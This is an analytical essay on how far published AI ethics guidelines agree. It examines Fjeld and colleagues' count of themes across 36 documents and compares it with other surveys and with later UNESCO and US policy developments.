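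The theme shares support the view that the documents agree. All 36 cover fairness, while one omits privacy, one omits accountability and two omit transparency, so at least 32 (89%) cover all four themes. The average document covers 6.9 of the eight themes. Fjeld and colleagues found that later documents tended to cover all eight, which suggests that authors were settling on a common list. Some may have copied it from earlier documents.

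To show that different kinds of author agree, one would want the share of documents that include each theme, broken down by author type and region. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* does not give a full breakdown, but it names some of the documents that lack a common theme or principle and counts references to human rights by author type.

### The documents that lack a theme

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, by a civil society coalition called the Public Voice, is the only document that omits privacy. Its supporting material draws on privacy law, so the coalition can hardly have been indifferent to the subject. Civil society is at 80% on privacy and every other author type is at 100%, but the whole difference comes from this one document out of five. The percentages alone could mislead readers into thinking that advocacy groups care less about privacy than companies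 do.

The two documents not counted as including transparency are both government texts, the Chinese white paper on AI standards and a report on AI in Mexico for the British Embassy there. But Fjeld and colleagues note that the white paper recommends transparency in its discussion of liability. If they had counted that passage, transparency would have appeared in 35 documents, the same number as privacy.

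Four documents lack the principle on non-discrimination and bias, and Fjeld and colleagues label all four as coming from the United States:

- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a group that includes several large technology companies (2016);
- a report by the US National Science and Technology Council (2016);
- the Asilomar AI Principles, from the Future of Life Institute (2017);
- IEEE's guidelines for engineers (2019).

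Three of the four documents date from 2016 or 2017, when much of the public debate about biased algorithms was only beginning, so their date, rather than their American origin, may explain the pattern. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) lists events that may have drawn attention to AI ethics, including a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The investigation found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the software was almost twice as likely to label black people as high-risk as white people. Four documents are too few to separate the effect of country from the effect of date.

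The four omissions may also depend on how the category is defined. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 guidelines, including these four, and marked each of the four as covering "fairness, non-discrimination, justice", a broader category than the bias principle. The two classifications are compatible, because all four documents also count towards Fjeld and colleagues' fairness theme through one of its other principles.

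### References to human rights

Author types differ more in how often they refer to human rights:

| Author type | Documents that refer to human rights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| Civil society | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Intergovernmental organisation | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Multistakeholder initiative | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Government | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| All | 23 of 36 | 64% |

This order surprised Fjeld and colleagues. Governments sign human rights treaties, so one would expect them to mention human rights more often than companies do. Companies may mention them partly out of habit, because United Nations guidelines have asked businesses to respect human rights since 2011 and many large firms already had a policy on the subject. Many of the government documents are national strategies, which are partly about helping the economy. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO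 Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compared 112 documents and found that those from public bodies focused on unemployment and economic growth.

The gap between companies and governments could be partly luck, because the numbers are small. Companies and governments wrote 21 of the documents, and 13 of those refer to human rights. If those 13 were a random selection from the 21, at least seven would be company documents about 7% of the time.

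Organizations can also easily refer to human rights and later weaken the reference, as Google did in 2025. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) applied a stricter test to 116 documents, counting only those that explicitly called for the promotion of human rights or warned against violating them. Slightly more than half passed.

### What the list of principles leaves out

Most of the documents that Fjeld and colleagues read before finalizing their list came from the United States and the European Union, so ideas that were more common elsewhere were less likely to get a label.

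Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI include a principle of fair competition. It covers companies that use a dominant position in AI to compete unfairly. Under the same principle, a country that holds most of the world's AI resources should not use them to collect other countries' data unfairly or infringe their sovereignty. Fjeld and colleagues have a principle on access to technology, which overlaps with this a little, but none on sovereignty. Their count therefore records what the Japanese text shares with Western ones but misses some of what is distinctive about it.

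A different list of principles from Fjeld and colleagues' would have picked up more topics. Corrêa and colleagues sorted the principles in 200 documents into 17 groups, one of which covers open source, fair competition and cooperation. About 46% of the British documents in their sample mention something from this group, though some of those may only call for open-source code. They also have groups for labour rights, children's rights and intellectual property, none of which is a principle on Fjeld and colleagues' list.

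### Documents that are not independent

The 36 documents represent fewer than 36 separate opinions, because the G20 adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and Fjeld and colleagues count the two identical texts as two documents.

Counting the OECD and G20 texts separately barely affects the theme shares. If k of the 36 documents contain a theme, including both of these, removing the G20 text lowers the theme's share from k/36 to (k − 1)/35, a fall of (36 − k)/1260. For a theme with 25 documents, such as the promotion of human values, the share would fall from 69.4% to 68.6%. If neither text contained the theme, the share would rise by at most 2.8 percentage points. The double count matters more for rare principles. One that appeared in four documents, including these two, would fall from 11.1% to 8.6%.

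Other documents are more loosely connected. Access Now wrote one of the five civil society documents and helped to write another, the Toronto Declaration. The European Commission wrote one of the European documents and appointed the expert group that wrote another. It isn't surprising that connected documents cover similar subjects, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated documents.

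### What other researchers counted

Several other teams made similar counts at around the same time. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined 84 documents and found no principle that appeared in all of them. Their shares, and Hagendorff's, are lower than those of Fjeld and colleagues:

| Subject | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) | Jobin and colleagues (84) | Hagendorff (21) |
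|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness or justice | 100% | 81% | 81% |
| Privacy | 97% | 56% | 81% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 97% | 71% | 81% |
| Transparency | 94% | 87% | 71% |

The gap on privacy is the largest. Part of it arises because Jobin and colleagues put consent under freedom and autonomy, while Fjeld and colleagues put it under privacy. A document that asks only for consent would therefore count towards privacy only in the Fjeld study. But this can explain only a little of the gap, because Fjeld and colleagues found a general call for privacy in 92% of their documents, even without counting consent or any other specific principle.

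On fairness, Jobin and colleagues included redress and the ability to challenge a decision under justice, whereas Fjeld and colleagues put appeals and remedies under accountability. The broader category used by Jobin and colleagues should therefore have had the higher share, but it has the lower one.

Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the choice of documents. Fjeld and colleagues picked prominent, general statements. Jobin and colleagues tried to find everything they could, through existing lists, Google searches and the references in each document. Their set included some texts on a single subject, such as automated driving or AI in radiology, whose authors had less reason to cover every issue. It also included very short texts, such as OpenAI's 441-word charter, in which Hagendorff found only four of his 22 issues, not including fairness.

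Jobin and colleagues read only documents in five European languages, and their list has none from China. Fjeld and colleagues included five Chinese documents and still found the themes in a higher share of documents, which supports their claim that the themes are not just Western.

The counts also depend on how much a document must say about a theme to qualify. Hagendorff generally ignored isolated mentions and marked an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph. He found no such discussion of fairness in the principles of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association. Fjeld and colleagues include the same principles among their 36 documents and count all 36 as covering fairness. That 100% figure may therefore depend on their rule that one mention is enough.

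### Differences that the theme shares hide

Schiff and colleagues designed their study to look for disagreement as well as consensus. They scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if the topic was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. Two people read each document separately and then resolved their disagreements.

They found that documents from public bodies and non-governmental organisations covered more topics, and in more depth, than those from companies. These documents also dealt more with law, and more people had usually helped write them. Companies tended to emphasise problems that seem to have a technical solution, such as biased algorithms. Non-governmental organisations covered a wider set of issues, including misinformation. This is better evidence on author types than Fjeld and colleagues offer, although it comes only from documents available in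 English.

The same pattern appears within themes. According to Jobin and colleagues, data protection authorities and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits as a route to transparency, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. A company that builds its own explanation tool controls what outsiders see, but an auditor might ask for something the company would rather not show. Companies also referred to discrimination much less often than to fairness or bias. Discrimination is a legal term in many countries, so a company that promises to avoid it may increase its risk of being sued.

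Differences between regions seem smaller. Corrêa and colleagues found the same top five groups of principles in Europe and North America. In Asia, the promotion of well-being and avoidance of harm (74%) replaced accountability (70%) in the top five, but the gap is probably no more than two documents. Ienca and Vayena compared members of the Council of Europe, its observer states and the rest of the world, and found that privacy, justice and fairness varied least among them. They counted a principle as present if their software found at least one related term in a document, so their result shows that authors in different regions use similar vocabulary.

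None of these studies covers the world evenly. Even among the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, less than 4.5% came from South America, Africa and Oceania combined. They believe debate is lively in places their search did not reach, partly because of language, and they mention African work on AI ethics that is not written as a list of principles. The studies also share many documents. Ienca and Vayena, for example, drew on the lists that Fjeld's and Jobin's teams compiled, so the similar results are not fully independent.

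### Whether shared words amount to agreement

Two authors can use the same word and want incompatible things. Most of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues read hold developers accountable for their systems, but some also hold users accountable, and a few even include the algorithms themselves. If a self-driving delivery robot injures someone, whom the victim can sue depends on which of these positions applies, and under the last one there may be nobody.

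The principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that reducing bias may require larger and more varied datasets, while privacy requires giving people more control over their data. A hospital might want more records from patients in a minority group so that its diagnostic software works better for them, but those patients might refuse to share their records. A document that endorses both fairness and privacy is counted under both themes whether or not it resolves this conflict.

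Hagendorff argues that the guidelines most often do not change decisions in AI development, because people who ignore them face no serious consequences. He also thinks companies use them to persuade lawmakers that new laws are unnecessary. Corrêa and colleagues classify 98% of their 200 documents as guidelines without legal force. Even among the government documents, less than a fifth proposed binding rules.

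Publishing a list of principles is easy, as the Atlantic Council (2021) points out. The harder work is deciding what a word such as "justice" requires in a particular setting and then building an organisation that can act on it. Franzke studied 70 guidelines and found they largely ignore how to apply principles to the use of technology, according to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025).

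More recent evidence suggests that practical work has been uneven across principles. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) examined 791 measures that researchers can use to evaluate AI systems against ethical principles. About 90% of them concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Responsibility appeared in 60 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied, but it is one of seven principles that together account for the remaining 10% or so of the measures. This may be because fairness is easier to measure. A researcher can compare error rates for men and women, but there is no obvious score for whether a company accepts responsibility when something goes wrong.

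Fjeld and colleagues concede that people have to interpret principles within a particular culture, that authors define the same principle differently, and that principles need to be part of a wider system of governance to have much force. They claim that the documents converge on a set of subjects, which is compatible with serious disagreement over what to do about them.

Corrêa and colleagues cite the researcher Elizabeth Seger, who argues that principles are a useful starting point for debates about regulation and can help bring cultural context into new rules. Ienca and Vayena similarly treat the most common principles as a guide to where governments may need binding law, though they warn that companies may promote self-regulation to avoid it. Some of the principles are now part of EU law, but several were in it before most of these documents were written, so it is hard to tell how much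 the documents contributed.

### Texts published since the report

In November 2021, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It includes fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability, safety and human oversight, and would probably count towards all eight themes. It also makes sustainability a separate principle. The states that adopted it included African governments, which had no document among the original 36. Its adoption is therefore stronger evidence of worldwide agreement on the themes than the original sample, although diplomats often reach agreement by leaving difficult terms undefined.

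The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. Its federal policy has since moved away from much of the fairness theme. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. An order issued the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a source of bias and requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

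A December 2025 order criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. The bank in the earlier loan example faced a similar choice between accurate prediction and equal approval rates. The administration and the Toronto Declaration both say they oppose bias, but the administration would favour accurate prediction, while the Toronto Declaration would also call for an explanation of why the two groups repay at different rates.
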